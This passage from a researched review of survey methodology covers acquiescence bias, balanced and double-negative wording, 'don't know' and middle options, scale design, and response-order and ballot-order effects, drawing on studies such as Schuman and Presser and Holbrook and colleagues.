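These differences are large. If two opinions truly correlate at 0.50, their measured correlation will be about 0.38 when the questions have a quality of 0.76 and 0.20 when they have a quality of 0.40, leaving aside any correlation that a shared format adds. More answer options did not improve the quality of agree/disagree questions. For those about the effects of immigration, quality was 0.44 to 0.47 with five options and 0.21 to 0.32 with eleven.

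The statement format sometimes did better. A third item about doctors, on whether they keep the whole truth from their patients, scored 0.21 in the item-specific format and 0.48 as a statement with "usually", perhaps because patients can't know the answer. In Belgium, the statements about work also did better than the item-specific questions. Earlier comparisons of the two formats had also given mixed results.

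Two flaws make the gap in the immigration comparison look larger than it should. First, the item-specific question asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants of a given group, while the statement said it should allow *more* of them. A person content with present numbers could answer "some" to the first and disagree with the second, and the analysis would treat this as a fault of the format. Second, the same item-specific question scored 0.85 to 0.89 when it came first and about 0.76 when it came an hour later, which is when all the agree/disagree versions appeared. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.76 and roughly 0.48, which is still a big difference. In the experiment about work, the statements came first and the item-specific questions still did better.

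It is less clear how much of the difference acquiescence explains. Saris and colleagues say their data can't show whether people agree with anything or each have a personal but consistent way of handling the ambiguous scale. Either explanation supports using item-specific questions, which *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree disagree questions*, a 2022 research synthesis, also recommends. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has adopted such questions for some of its items.

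### Belief in rumours and conspiracy theories

Acquiescence distorts poll results most when few people hold a belief, because a small share of respondents who agree automatically can then outnumber the real believers. Pollsters studying belief in conspiracy theories nearly always read out the theory and ask whether it is true.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025), Hill and Roberts wrote reversed versions of 53 such questions about rumours and political facts, and tested both versions in six surveys in the United States and China. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people appeared to hold the belief when the question stated it than when the question denied it.

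The size of the gap varied widely. A question on whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon showed almost none. But 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, while only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. Questions of value also showed a gap, with 80% agreeing that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat and 52% disagreeing that they need not accept one. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect. This is some evidence against the idea that acquiescent respondents are merely lazy, though payment can't help people who don't know the answer.

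Reversing a statement usually means adding "not", and rejecting a negative statement is hard. Confusion might explain the gap on the FBI question, since anyone who stumbled over the negative would seem not to know a true fact. For unpopular beliefs, though, confusion should narrow the gap. About 24% agreed that ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, and 12% disagreed with the statement that they do not need to be. People who misread the negative version would mostly have been opponents of violence who disagreed by mistake, so confusion should have raised the 12%.

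Acquiescence also exaggerated political differences. It was greater among people who called themselves very conservative or very liberal, and for claims that suited the respondent's own side. For a set of prominent fake news stories, the link between ideology and belief was 45% weaker with the reversed questions.

Hill and Roberts recommend asking both versions and combining the results, most simply by averaging them. This removes the bias if it is equally large in both directions, which they say nobody has tested. That assumption looks doubtful for rare beliefs. Suppose 5% of people believe a rumour and, as in the airport example, a fifth agree with anything. With the original question, 24% appear to believe it (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), and with the reversed one, 4% do. The average is 14%, nearly three times the true figure, because averaging in effect counts half of the people who agree with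 everything as believers. Saris and colleagues make a similar objection to the common practice of mixing positive and negative statements in one list, which puts acquiescent people in the middle of the scale though there is no reason to think they belong there.

### Education and acquiescence

Older research found the most acquiescence among people with little schooling, and Hill and Roberts at first reported the same. Other researchers then noticed that the survey company had used −3105 as the code for missing education data for 14 of the 2,055 people, and that the analysis had included it as an actual education level. Without those 14 people, the relationship reversed, and acquiescence was greatest among the most educated.

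*Survey quality and acquiescence bias* tested this surprising result in August 2025. It repeated the experiment on Lucid, the online platform that had supplied the original respondents, and on a second panel with a better record for response quality. Acquiescence averaged about 12 points on Lucid and again rose with education, while on the second panel it averaged about 5 points and was unrelated to education.

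The most likely explanation is that some Lucid respondents who claimed to be highly educated were not. In the original data, about 35% of those claiming a postgraduate degree said that the Clinton Foundation had bought $137 million in illegal arms when the statement asserted it, compared with about 14% when the statement denied it. They were also unusually likely to believe false stories that suited the other party. People who invent a degree to qualify for paid surveys probably don't read the questions closely. Few people have postgraduate degrees, so a small number of false claims can distort that group's results. Attention checks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

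The reversed finding should therefore carry little weight, but the better panel does not support the older view either, at least for these questions. Its results also suggest that much of the acquiescence Hill and Roberts measured came from careless respondents on one platform, and that 5 points is a more realistic average for attentive people judging political rumours.

### Three ways to balance a question

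A question can state only one side of an issue without asking for agreement. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether, in a serious fuel shortage, there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes. Others heard the same question with "or do you oppose such a law?" at the end. Shaeffer and colleagues report that support was 38.3% with the one-sided version and 29.4% with the balanced version.

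This 9-point shift seems larger than usual. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* reports that Schuman and Presser's experiments found no significant difference between one-sided and balanced questions, but a 1996 meta-analysis by Narayan and Krosnick found that balancing reduces support for the side mentioned first. These findings can both be true if the typical effect is only a few points, too small to detect reliably in a single experiment but detectable across several combined. According to Effortmark, the effects are small because most questions already make it clear that "no" is a possible answer.

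A question can mention the opposing side briefly ("should or should not") or restate the whole proposal in negative form. Stanley Payne argued in 1951 that adding only "or not" might not present the negative side fairly. Shaeffer and colleagues tested this in two national telephone polls in 2002, which asked whether the government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights during the war on terrorism.

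In June, 67.4% said it was doing enough when the question used the brief form and 66.5% when it used the full form. In December the researchers put the question near the end of a long interview, where tired respondents might be more likely to choose the first position they heard. This time 64.2% said so with the brief form and 63.6% with the full form. With both polls combined, the difference is under 1 point with a margin of error of about 4, so a large effect on this question is very unlikely. Answers to the full form were also no better at predicting answers to related questions. Earlier experiments had similar results. In one, 73% said they got enough exercise when the alternative was "or not", and 72% when it was "or too little physical exercise". The evidence covers only a handful of topics, but it gives no reason to think the extra words are worth the time.

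*Web survey experiments* reports that answers did change in Schuman and Presser's experiments when they balanced a question with a substantive counterargument, and that the result could depend on which counterargument they chose. With a counterargument, the fuel question might have ended "or would such a law be too hard to enforce?" We would expect answers to change if people answer from the considerations that come to mind. Respondents can work out "or do you oppose it" for themselves, but they may not have thought about how hard a heating law would be to enforce.

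A counterargument can also change what the second answer means. Someone who opposes the law on grounds of personal freedom, but thinks it would be easy to enforce, has no suitable answer to that version of the question. So adding an argument to one side doesn't make a question fairer in the way that adding "or oppose" does. The writer would have to add an argument to the other side too, and the result would then depend on which two arguments the writer picked and how good they are. Schuman and Presser found in 1977 that adding a counterargument changes the percentages more than it changes how opinion relates to education.

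### Double negatives

In 1992 the Roper organisation, polling for the American Jewish Committee, asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened. About 22% said it was possible, and another 12% were unsure. The result caused alarm when it came out in 1993 because it seemed to mean that a third of Americans doubted the Holocaust.

In Roper's earlier question, respondents had to say it was *impossible* that the Holocaust *never* happened in order to say that it did. In 1994, Roper instead asked whether people thought it possible that the extermination never happened or felt certain that it did. About 1% chose "possible" and 91% were certain.

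This was not a split-ballot experiment. The two surveys were more than a year apart, and in between the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum opened and *Schindler's List* reached cinemas. The new question also replaced "impossible" with "certain that it happened", which may be easier to say for someone reluctant to call anything impossible. But a real change of 21 points in so short a time is hard to believe. If 1% of people truly had doubts and about a fifth mixed up the negatives in the first question, that confusion would have been enough to produce the 22%. Almost everyone believed that the Holocaust had happened, so almost everyone who made the mistake would have been counted as a doubter.

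Milder negatives such as "rarely" also cause errors. In the European experiment on doctors, some people judged the statement that doctors *usually* discuss a treatment with their patients before deciding on it, and others that they *rarely* do. A respondent who thinks doctors do discuss treatments has to disagree with "rarely", which amounts to a double negative. Reliability was 0.59 for "usually" and 0.46 for "rarely". Saris and colleagues warn against reversing half the statements in a list to correct for acquiescence, because the reversed statements add their own errors.

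### Testing referendum questions

A referendum uses only one version of the question, and the answer is binding or nearly so. The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, tests proposed wordings on members of the public and advises on changes.

For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Some people who tried out the question thought "Do you agree" steered voters towards yes. The Electoral Commission advised removing the phrase, and the question on the ballot paper was "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

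The government's 2015 bill for the referendum on European Union membership proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should remain a member, with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission was concerned that this question named only one of the two outcomes and made its supporters the "yes" side. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing yes and no with answers that stated each outcome. Parliament adopted both changes, and in 2016 about 52% voted to leave.

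The Commission relied mainly on interviews and group discussions, which can reveal that people misunderstand a question or think it unfair but can't measure how many votes a wording would change. Survey experiments allow a rough estimate. "Do you agree that" is the form most open to acquiescence, so there was good reason to remove it. Adding "or leave" to the European question resembles the brief balancing that usually shifts answers by a few points at most, and voters who have been through a long campaign should be harder to sway than people hearing about a heating law for the first time. But the margin in 2016 was under 4 points, so a wording that moved 2% of voters from one side to the other would have been enough to change the result.

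## Which answers are offered

The British ballot paper of 2016 offered two answers and no way to express doubt. A survey can also offer "don't know", a middle position or a long list of options. Changing the answers offered can shift the results even when the question stays the same.

In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, adding a "no opinion" or middle option changed the number of people taking a side a lot but hardly changed the ratio between the sides. Suppose 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it. If a new "no opinion" answer attracts a quarter of each side, the result becomes 45% for, 30% against and 25% with no opinion. The policy loses its majority, but supporters still outnumber opponents by three to two. If all 25 points came from supporters instead, the result would be 35% for and 40% against, and the policy would look unpopular.

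### "No opinion" and "don't know"

Schuman and Presser asked some people whether the local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and 6.8% volunteered that they didn't know. For another group the question ended "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", and 29.0% chose that answer, Effortmark reports.

A survey can ask people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. Kalton and Schuman report that this usually raised the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 percentage points, but by much less on a very familiar topic and much more on an unfamiliar one. In *No opinion filters*, Hippler (1988) counts the effect of offering "no opinion" among the most reliable findings on question wording.

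Offering a "no opinion" option matters most when hardly anyone knows the subject. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few people, if any, would have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question didn't offer "no opinion", compared with 10% or fewer when it did. Bishop and colleagues had similar results with an issue they had made up. Schuman and Presser concluded that people guess what the law is from its name, often wrongly, and then give a reasonable answer about the law they have imagined, so these opinions are not necessarily random. People seem to have done this with the Monetary Control Bill.

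Analysts usually leave out the "don't know" answers and compare the two sides. When Schuman and Presser did this, they found that in most cases offering a "don't know" option did not significantly change the split between the sides, and the split's relationship to characteristics such as education changed little. Relationships between opinions were less stable. Screening out people with no opinion made one of them stronger and another weaker.

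However, the steady ratio is weak evidence about who chooses the new answer. Suppose a fifth of the sample has no opinion and will guess at random if the survey offers only two sides, while everyone else splits 60 to 40. Without a "no opinion" answer, the result will be 58 to 42 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58). The guessing shifts each side's share by only 2 points, so experiments of ordinary size would find "no change" whether the people who choose "no opinion" would otherwise have guessed or answered sincerely.

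### Whether the option removes guesses or opinions

Researchers disagree about whether people who choose "don't know" would otherwise have given a real opinion. If many people have no opinion on policy, as Converse believed, the option screens out answers that don't reflect one. According to the satisficing account, it lets people who do have an opinion avoid the effort of working out what it is.

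In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues used face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 to defend the satisficing account, in which people choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of working out an answer. If offering "don't know" mainly removed guesses, the remaining answers should be of better quality. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports that Krosnick's team found fewer usable answers and no improvement in quality, and that many survey organisations have since left the option out. People may also choose "don't know" to hide an opinion. Berinsky found in 2004 that it lets them avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration.

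Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, describe an experiment that also seems to favour Krosnick's side. Everyone who said they had no opinion on an issue went on to answer a general question about it. Schwarz and Hippler think people expect difficult questions when asked whether they have an opinion, especially in strong terms such as whether they have "thought enough" about the issue, so they don't mention their general views. But about 30% of people will give a view on a law they know nothing about, so answering a question when pressed doesn't prove that someone already had an opinion.

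In late 2022, Elkjær and Wlezien tested the two accounts by asking 4,810 Americans from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half saw a "don't know" option. The other half could only skip a question, which they did 10 times out of 19,240. With the option, 15% of responses were "don't know" or skips, rising to 38.5% on the estate tax, a federal tax on what people leave when they die. Average support for the eight policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it, and on three issues the majority disappeared. But among people who took a side, the average shift was only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

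People who were offered a "don't know" option were also more confident in the answers they gave, most of all on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as a sign that the option removes guesses. But confidence would also be higher if people with weak but real opinions were the most likely to choose "don't know".

Better evidence for guessing comes from the 18% of the sample who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. They were almost evenly divided on whether to keep the estate tax when the option was not offered, but when it was, 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Their answers also moved 5 to 7 points away from an even split on infrastructure, abortion and transgender military service. The best-informed people barely shifted on any of these four issues. But on border security, capital gains tax and vaccine mandates, the poorly informed did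 not shift in the direction expected from guessing.

Even on the estate tax, guessing probably explains only part of the shift. If half of the poorly informed group had guessed and 39% of the other half had wanted to keep the tax, the overall share for keeping it would have been 44.5%, but the actual share was nearly 50%. The rest of the shift may be chance, since the group was small, or some people who could not say "don't know" may have chosen to keep the tax because the status quo is easy to defend.

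On familiar issues, offering a no-opinion option probably mainly reduces the number of usable answers and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. On obscure issues, it probably also removes guesses by people who know little. A researcher who wants informed opinion on an obscure issue therefore has good reason to offer it. The same trade-off arises in deciding whether the judge of an AI debate may return no verdict.

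### A middle option

Explicitly offering a middle answer such as "about right", instead of waiting for people to volunteer it, also reduces the number of people who take a side. Kalton and Schuman report that this raised the share giving a neutral answer by 10 to 20 points in Presser and Schuman's 1980 experiments and by 15 to 49 points in a 1980 series by Kalton and colleagues.

The evidence is more divided on whether offering a middle option changes the ratio between the two sides than on whether offering "no opinion" does. In Presser and Schuman's experiments, and in earlier ones, the middle option drew from each side in proportion to its size, so the ratio stayed the same. In two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton's team, the ratio changed. Schwarz and Hippler add a 1987 series by Bishop in which a middle option affected the conclusions a reader would draw about the two sides.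 Schwarz and Hippler could not say why the ratio changes in some experiments and not in others.

The effect of a middle option on the balance of opinion may depend on which side has more lukewarm people. If 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, and half of the supporters but only a tenth of the opponents are lukewarm, a middle option that attracts all the lukewarm people leaves 30% for and 36% against. Opponents now outnumber supporters, though no one has changed their mind. If the same share of each side is lukewarm, the ratio of supporters to opponents stays the same. Researchers could test this by asking people how strongly they feel.

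Offering a middle answer tends to lower the number of "don't know" responses. This suggests that some people who choose the middle have no opinion, rather than a neutral one, and find the middle answer less awkward than admitting that.

### A list or an open question

The list of answers offered with a question can change which answer is most common. Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Half chose from a card with five answers, and the other half answered in their own words, which the researchers sorted into categories.

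| Most preferred in a job | From the list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not listed | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not listed | 15.4% |
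| Work conditions | Not listed | 14.9% |

More people chose advancement than income when they were given a card listing five categories, but far more named income than advancement when they answered in their own words. Almost 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five categories, yet only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that was not on it.

The first list may have been a bad one, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one based on what people had said in their own words and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares for the five answers common to both versions still differed. The format also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but not to name them unprompted. In the later experiments, better-educated people were less likely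 to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear relationship with education.

The gap was even larger when Schuman and Presser asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. *Other problems with polls* reports that 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% came up with it on their own.

People are more likely to give an answer when it appears on a list, partly because recognising an answer is easier than recalling one. When a question is open, people also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and they may not know what kind of answer the researcher wants. A list solves these problems only for the answers it includes. People rarely give the others, because few use an "other" category even when there is one. Schwarz and Hippler therefore recommend open questions for finding out what is on people's minds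 and lists for comparing the importance of many issues.

Open questions are not necessarily more accurate than closed ones. People with less schooling are especially likely to leave them unanswered, and Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list of answers sometimes classifies people better. Schuman and Presser advised researchers to start with open questions, use the responses to write the list, and then compare the two formats.

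### The range of a scale

When people report their own behaviour, they use the response scale as information. In *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". On the first scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second.

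The sample was small, so this 21-point shift has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but the Many Labs 1 project later reproduced the effect with a much larger sample. Unlike a "don't know" option, the new range removed nobody from the count. It changed the proportion of heavy viewers from roughly one in six to more than one in three, and the two figures cannot both be right, as with Kalton and Schuman's income question.

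The likely explanation is that evenings in front of the television blend together in memory, so people estimate instead of counting. They probably assume the researcher knows how much people usually watch and has put the typical amount in the middle of the scale, which is one to two hours in the first version and three to four in the second. They then place themselves relative to that middle.

Other results support this account. People with the low scale gave lower estimates of how much television the average person watches. They also rated television as more important in their lives, although they reported watching less. In a second experiment with 79 employees, those with the low scale were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure time. Ticking a box near the top had apparently led them to think they watched more than most people. The effect of the scale disappeared when people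 could refresh their memory by looking at a programme guide, and it was larger when they reported on someone else's behaviour, which they knew less about.

The range can also affect how other people interpret the answers. Experienced doctors were more likely to suspect a serious condition when a patient reported a symptom "twice a week" on a low-frequency scale than on a high-frequency one.

If a question is vague, the range of answers offered may change what people think it is about. In another experiment, researchers asked people how often they felt "really annoyed". Those given a low-frequency scale later described more extreme annoyances as typical of their experience than those given a high-frequency scale, presumably because they took the low frequencies to mean that the question was about serious annoyances. The two groups were therefore counting different things. Asking for a number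 of hours or occasions, without listing options, avoids suggesting a range.

### The numbers on a scale

Even the numbers on a rating scale can change people's answers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life, on an 11-step scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". For some, the steps were numbered 0 to 10, and 34% chose one of the lowest six (0 to 5). For others, they were numbered −5 to +5, and only 13% chose one of the lowest six (−5 to 0). With both scales converted to 0–10, the average was 6.4 in the first group and 7.3 in the second.

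Schwarz and colleagues prefer the explanation that the numbers change the meaning of the words. "Not at all successful" means a lack of success when it appears next to a 0, but suggests outright failure next to a −5. Someone who has had neither triumphs nor disasters will therefore choose a higher position on the scale that starts at −5.

People may also dislike giving themselves a negative number, especially in front of an interviewer. But the shift appeared again when 101 students answered an anonymous questionnaire, and it was about as large when they rated their parents as when they rated themselves. In a third experiment, 22 students read about someone who had rated their own exam success two steps above the bottom of the scale. On average, they guessed that this person had failed 1.73 exams if the number was −3 and 0.91 if it was 2. The experiment was very small and tested how people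 read ratings, not how they give them, but a dislike of rating oneself negatively can't explain its result.

The right numbering depends on the question. Schwarz and colleagues advise numbering a scale from 0 upwards when it measures how much of something a person has, and from negative to positive when the bottom of the scale means the opposite of the top.

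## The order of the answers

An answer can gain an advantage from being presented first, which survey researchers call *primacy*, or last, which they call *recency*. By the 1980s experiments had found both effects, though many had found neither. Krosnick and Alwin proposed in 1987 that the direction of the effect depends on whether people read the answers or hear them.

### Reading a list and hearing one

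People who read the options from a card can spend as long as they like on the first one. It may become the standard against which they compare the rest, and by the time they reach the later options they are still thinking about the earlier ones. People also look mainly for reasons in favour of an option, as they do with a statement they are asked to agree with, so the more they think about an option, the more reasons they find to choose it. Satisficing also favours early options, because a person who takes the first acceptable answer doesn't consider the later ones. This should matter most when the list is long and several options seem about equally good.

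When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before it. Only the last option is followed by a pause, so it gets the most thought, and it is also the freshest in memory. The same habit of looking for reasons in favour of an option therefore helps the early options on a card and the last option on the telephone. In a long spoken list, memory can help the options at both ends, since people tend to remember the first few items as well as the last few.

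An experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey tested the theory's predictions about reading. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child. Two-thirds of the sample saw the usual order and the rest saw it reversed. Krosnick and Alwin analysed the 1,351 people who gave complete answers. The table shows the six qualities whose results differed most between the two orders.

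| Quality | Places on the two cards | Chosen when near the top | Chosen when near the bottom | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3rd and 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| Good manners | 1st and 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% | 16.3 |
| Considerate of others | 3rd and 11th | 39.5% | 24.9% | 14.6 |
| A good student | 1st and 13th | 16.4% | 6.5% | 9.9 |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 2nd and 12th | 24.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 |
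| Tries hard to succeed | 2nd and 12th | 19.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 |

All six qualities did better near the top of the card, by 11.6 points on average. The order of priorities also changed. Good manners ranked fifth on the usual card and eleventh on the reversed one, while being considerate rose from sixth to third and honesty stayed first. Qualities in the middle of the card, whose positions hardly changed, mostly kept their support.

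The survey did not assign the cards entirely at random, and the people who saw the usual order were better educated, which probably hid part of the effect. Better-educated people tend to care less about manners in a child and more about consideration, so education alone should have made this group choose manners less often than the other group, but it chose manners much more often.

Two further results fit the idea that people were saving effort. When the interviewers next asked which three qualities were least important, order made almost no difference to the answers. By then people had been through the card once and had only ten qualities left to consider. Krosnick and Alwin also compared people who had been to college and did well on a short vocabulary test with people who had not been to college and did less well. Only one of the six qualities in the table shifted significantly in the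 first group, but all six did in the second. Part of that contrast comes from the sizes of the groups, though the shifts were also larger in the second group for four of the six qualities.

Krosnick and Alwin found that the order of the card had less effect on how the choices related to one another. On both cards, the answers reflected the same contrast between people who value obedience and people who value independence. The link between that contrast and income appeared stronger on the reversed card, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they could not explain it.

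### Two answers over the telephone

That experiment could not test the prediction about speech because nobody in it heard the list, but Gallup's telephone polls could. Gallup routinely read the answers in one order to a random half of its respondents and in the opposite order to the rest. For *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007), Allyson Holbrook, Krosnick and two colleagues collected 548 of these experiments from 149 surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Every question offered two answers, and the average experiment had 853 respondents. The researchers took the share choosing an answer when it came last and subtracted the share choosing it when it came first, so a positive figure means recency.

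Recency effects were significant in 19.2% of the experiments, or about 105. Primacy effects were significant in 1.8%, or about ten, which is no more than chance would produce. The mean shift was 2.19 points in favour of the answer read last. If the public were evenly divided, an answer would get about 51.1% when it came last and 48.9% when first. The theory predicts this direction for spoken questions. The shift is much smaller than on the card of children's qualities, but choosing between two answers is far easier than picking three out of thirteen.

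Holbrook and colleagues then looked for features of the questions that went with larger shifts, holding the others constant:

- Hard wording had the clearest effect. They scored each question from 0 to 1, using the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. A question scoring 0.1 higher had a shift about 1.8 points larger.
- Answers that were whole sentences added 1.9 points compared with single words. Answers that were phrases made no clear difference.
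- Each earlier question in the interview added 0.03 points, so a question asked after 50 others would have a shift about 1.5 points larger than the same question at the start. This held only for longer interviews. Among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, place made no detectable difference.
- Answers that raised two separate ideas, such as "trustworthy" and "dangerous", had shifts about 0.9 points larger than simple opposites such as "friendly" and "not friendly", though this was only marginally significant.

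Schooling also mattered, mostly for hard questions. The last column of the table gives the estimated change in the shift when a question's difficulty score is 0.1 higher.

| Education | Mean shift (points) | Effect of 0.1 more difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.89 | 2.8 |
| Finished high school, no college | 2.62 | 2.1 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | 0.1 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from people with some college. Hard wording made the shift much larger for people without college and barely larger for the rest. Satisficing theory predicts this compounding, and Holbrook and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence of it for response order.

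The mean shift was about the same for people under 65 (2.21 points) and people 65 and older (2.07 points). Earlier work on Schuman and Presser's experiments had found larger effects among older people. Education may explain that earlier result, because older Americans had noticeably less schooling than younger ones in the 1970s, a gap that had narrowed by the 1990s.

### What the average hides

A mean of 2.19 points does not describe a typical question well. An experiment with 853 people has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so only shifts of roughly 6 points or more count as significant. The 79% of experiments without a significant result therefore include many questions whose answers may well have moved by 2 or 3 points, and many where order had no effect.

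The size of the shift probably varied between questions. If every question had a true shift of exactly 2.19 points, experiments of this size would find significant recency in about 9% of cases with a two-sided test, or 16% with a one-sided test. The actual figure was 19%, so some questions probably had much larger shifts than the average, and others none. The hundred or so questions with significant recency typically shifted by 6 points or more, but selecting only significant results exaggerates the size of the shifts, because some reached significance partly by chance.

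The features listed above help identify which questions are prone to order effects, but they account for only 17% of the variation between experiments. Much of the rest is sampling noise. Order is likely to matter little when a pollster reads out two short, simple answers early in an interview, and more when the answers are two long sentences read near the end. In either case, the pollster can't predict the shift for a particular question.

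### Questions that sound finished too early

The wording that leads up to the answers also affects the shift. Some questions make it clear that people should wait for the choices, usually by starting with "Which of the following". Others sound like yes-or-no questions until people reach the second answer, as in "Do you think that President Bill Clinton is trustworthy or dangerous?" A third type sounds complete before it gives any answers: "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?"

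Recency was strongest in questions that told people to wait. It was slightly weaker, though not significantly so, in questions that sounded like yes-or-no questions, and it almost disappeared in those that sounded open. Compared with telling people to wait, the open-sounding form reduced the shift by 1.5 points overall. The reduction was 4.5 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.7 among high school graduates who had gone no further, and about zero among people with some college.

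The likely reason is that people start to form an answer after the first sentence. Someone asked "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" may think "I wouldn't trust him" before hearing the options. That person then only has to listen for the option that fits, and is no more likely to choose the last one. People asked "Which of the following" can't start forming an answer until the list ends, and then they consider the last option first.

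Holbrook and colleagues checked part of this explanation by timing the pauses in recordings of 71 Gallup interviews. Interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds before the options in an open-sounding question, and 0.32 seconds between the two options in a question that sounded like yes or no. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is just 0.06 seconds, was only marginally significant, and comes from one question of each type.

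The small shift also does not prove that people answered the open-sounding questions more carefully. Some may have stopped listening at the first option that roughly matched their view (a primacy effect), while others waited and favoured the last option, and the two effects would cancel out in the total.

### Written lists and rating scales

Web survey respondents read the options themselves, as people given a card do, and eye-tracking can show where they look. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, linked people's tendency to choose early options, regardless of content, to where they directed their attention. Respondents were also reluctant to look at options that were hidden at first, or to read a definition that was one click away. Some people took many more of these shortcuts than others.

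Most questions in modern questionnaires, however, offer a scale rather than a list of unlike things. A scale, such as five steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", can run in only two directions, and reversing it seems to matter less than reversing a list. *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking* reports an experiment in which 84 people used scales that ran in either direction, some laid out across the screen and some down it. The effects were relatively small, and more likely when the scale ran down the screen. People did not read every step, and did not pay equal attention to the ones they read.

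The effect may be smaller on a scale than on a list because skipping steps is less risky on a scale. A respondent who sees "strongly agree" at one end can guess what the other end says, but one who stops a third of the way down a list of children's qualities can't guess the rest.

A larger study found almost no effect from the order of the answers. In *Response-Order Effects for Self-report Questionnaires*, Mackinnon and Wang (2020) had 774 people, mostly students at a Canadian university, rate 82 statements about their mood, well-being and perfectionism. The statements appeared in grids, several to a page, with "strongly agree" on the left for a random half of the participants and on the right for the rest. Mackinnon and Wang had expected people to choose "strongly agree" more often when it came first, as an earlier study by Mackinnon and Firth had found with questions partly about drinking.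 Instead, participants chose it about 15% of the time in both orders.

"Strongly disagree" got slightly more of the answers when it came first, 12.5% compared with 10.8%. Mackinnon and Wang put little trust in this primacy effect, because they had run many tests and the result would not have passed a slightly stricter one. They also measured how well people could tell real names and terms from invented ones, as a rough sign of ability, and how readily people claimed to know things. Neither was related to the size of the order effect. Few of the students scored very high on either measure, so this is weak evidence about whether schooling matters for written scales as it does on the telephone.

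Layout might explain part of the disagreement between studies. Mackinnon and Wang describe a 2019 experiment by Terentev and Maloshonok with 22,910 students on online courses. When each question had its own page and the options were listed vertically, 35% said they were completely new to the subject if that option came first, compared with 30% if it did not. When the same survey used grids, students chose "strongly disagree" less often if it came first, which is the opposite of a primacy effect.

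Readers can also draw conclusions from the order of the answers, which is different from running out of patience. Neuert and Yan used eye-tracking to follow up earlier experiments on a rule of thumb called "left and top means first", by which people assume that a series naturally starts with the leftmost or topmost option.

When the order of written answers matters, the earlier ones usually benefit. The exceptions are mostly rating scales in grids. The benefit can exceed 10 points when people choose from a long list of appealing options, but it is usually no more than a few points on a scale. All of these options were a few words or a short phrase, so the experiments give only indirect guidance about longer passages, such as the written arguments a judge in an AI debate might read.

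### Names on a ballot

A ballot paper is a written list too, and its order can decide who holds office. Some American states draw the order by lot, so their elections serve as experiments on the effect of name order. California has done so since 1975, when its Supreme Court ended the practice of putting incumbents first. Before each election, officials draw all 26 letters from a lottery container and use the resulting alphabet to order the names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom.

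In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) analysed 473 candidates in statewide races from 1978 to 2002. In their simple model, a voter reads down the ballot and stops when the likely gain from considering another name no longer justifies the effort. Order should then matter most where voters know least and the ballot gives the least information. The table shows how much candidates gained from being listed first rather than in any other position, in percentage points of the total vote in general elections and of the party's vote in party primaries.

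| Candidates | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Greens | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

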